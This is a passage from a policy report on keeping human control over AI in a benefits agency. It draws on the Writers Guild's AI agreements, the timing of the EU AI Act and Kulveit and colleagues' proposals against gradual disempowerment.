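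Once the agency depends on a model, the vendor becomes an incumbent too, with lawyers, contacts in the ministry and technical knowledge that nobody else has. If the agency later tries to remove the model, the vendor can use the same four forms of power to resist.

### What the Hollywood writers obtained

The best-known bargain over AI comes from American film and television. In 2023, writers ended a 148-day strike with an agreement between their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), and the major studios. WGA (2023) lists its main terms on AI:

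- AI can't write or rewrite literary material, and studios can't use its output to reduce a writer's credit.
- Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to.
- The company must tell writers if any material it gives them comes from AI.

According to DLA Piper (2023), the agreement also required studios to hire at least three writer-producers on most series, except where one writer or team writes every episode. This rule may protect human control as much as the AI clauses do, because it keeps several people practising the work.

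The writers had demanded a ban on using their material to train AI, as the law firm McGuireWoods notes. On that issue, they won only the right to keep arguing that existing contracts or laws already forbade such use.

The next agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. WGA (2026) reports that it keeps all the 2023 protections and adds a requirement that companies notify the union in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but can't veto it. The agreement also requires more pay-television and streaming series to have two writers, besides the head writer, during production.

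This is evidence that bargained limits on AI can survive a renewal even after AI has improved greatly. It is weaker evidence of how often studios obeyed them. The union's main concern in 2026 was its health fund, which rising costs and a shortage of work had strained. Screen Daily reports that 90.38% of voters approved the deal, but only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. Low turnout may mean members were content, or that fewer of them still had regular work to protect.

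Collective bargaining fits reconfiguration best because it can govern changes inside an existing organisation. A caseworkers' union could ask for terms similar to those in the writers' agreement: no caseworker has to use the model, the model's draft never counts as a decision, and each team keeps a minimum number of people who can decide claims. Such terms bind only the employers who sign them, so a new studio that made series entirely with AI and never signed the writers' agreement could ignore it.

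A union has to bargain while the employer still needs its members. A strike at a benefits agency would delay payments to claimants, so charities that advise claimants should have a say in what the union asks for.

### Quick measures and deep ones

A sensible measure can still take effect too late. Wesche and Hendriks describe a trade-off between the speed and depth of change. For example, electric cars have spread faster than car sharing, partly because they disrupt incumbents, users and policymakers less.

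The measures to protect human control that are easiest to adopt probably change little. A ministry can order a warning label on every draft within a week, with little objection. Rebuilding a workforce or rewriting a statute takes years and creates opponents. The ministry will therefore be tempted to add labels and signatures, which leave the system's architecture unchanged.

The EU's AI Act illustrates the risk of waiting for a deeper measure. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems because the standards and authorities needed to apply it were delayed. An agency could reorganise its work around a model and lose its experienced staff before August 2030, when Article 14 would require effective oversight from people who had never decided a claim unaided.

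Wesche and Hendriks suggest studying how quick changes to parts of a system can trigger changes in the whole. For an agency, this would mean choosing quick measures that make deeper ones easier, which a warning label does not do. A freeze on dismissing experienced caseworkers takes one decision and keeps a return to manual work possible. A log of who changed each draft, and why, provides evidence that parliament can use to write a better statute.

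Introducing a deep measure quickly can also weaken human control. If a ministry had only 16 people able to decide claims and banned the model overnight, most claimants would be left without a decision. The ministry would have to rebuild its workforce first and then withdraw the model in stages.

### Proposals for society as a whole

One agency can't protect itself from changes in the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response on that larger scale:

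1. *Measuring the problem.* Researchers would track AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex legislation has become.
2. *Limiting AI's influence.* Governments would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax revenue from AI to support people and pay for their participation in important sectors.
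3. *Strengthening people's influence.* This includes faster and more representative democracy, AI output that people can understand, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests.
4. *Aligning whole systems.* Researchers would study how societies made up of people and AI could keep serving human values, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment".

Most of the measures in this section are of the second kind, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value people give up under a limit, the more they gain by evading it. A country that adopts strict limits may also fall behind countries that don't.

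The proposals to strengthen people's influence also have problems. An AI delegate that argued a claimant's case might help her greatly, but she would depend on another AI system and the company that runs it. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because a state that followed public opinion more closely would be more vulnerable if AI distorted that opinion.

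*Gradual Disempowerment* acknowledges that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process it describes. It calls limits stopgaps, but its reasons apply less to a benefits agency, which has no competitors and can keep its 313 caseworkers for as long as parliament will pay for them.
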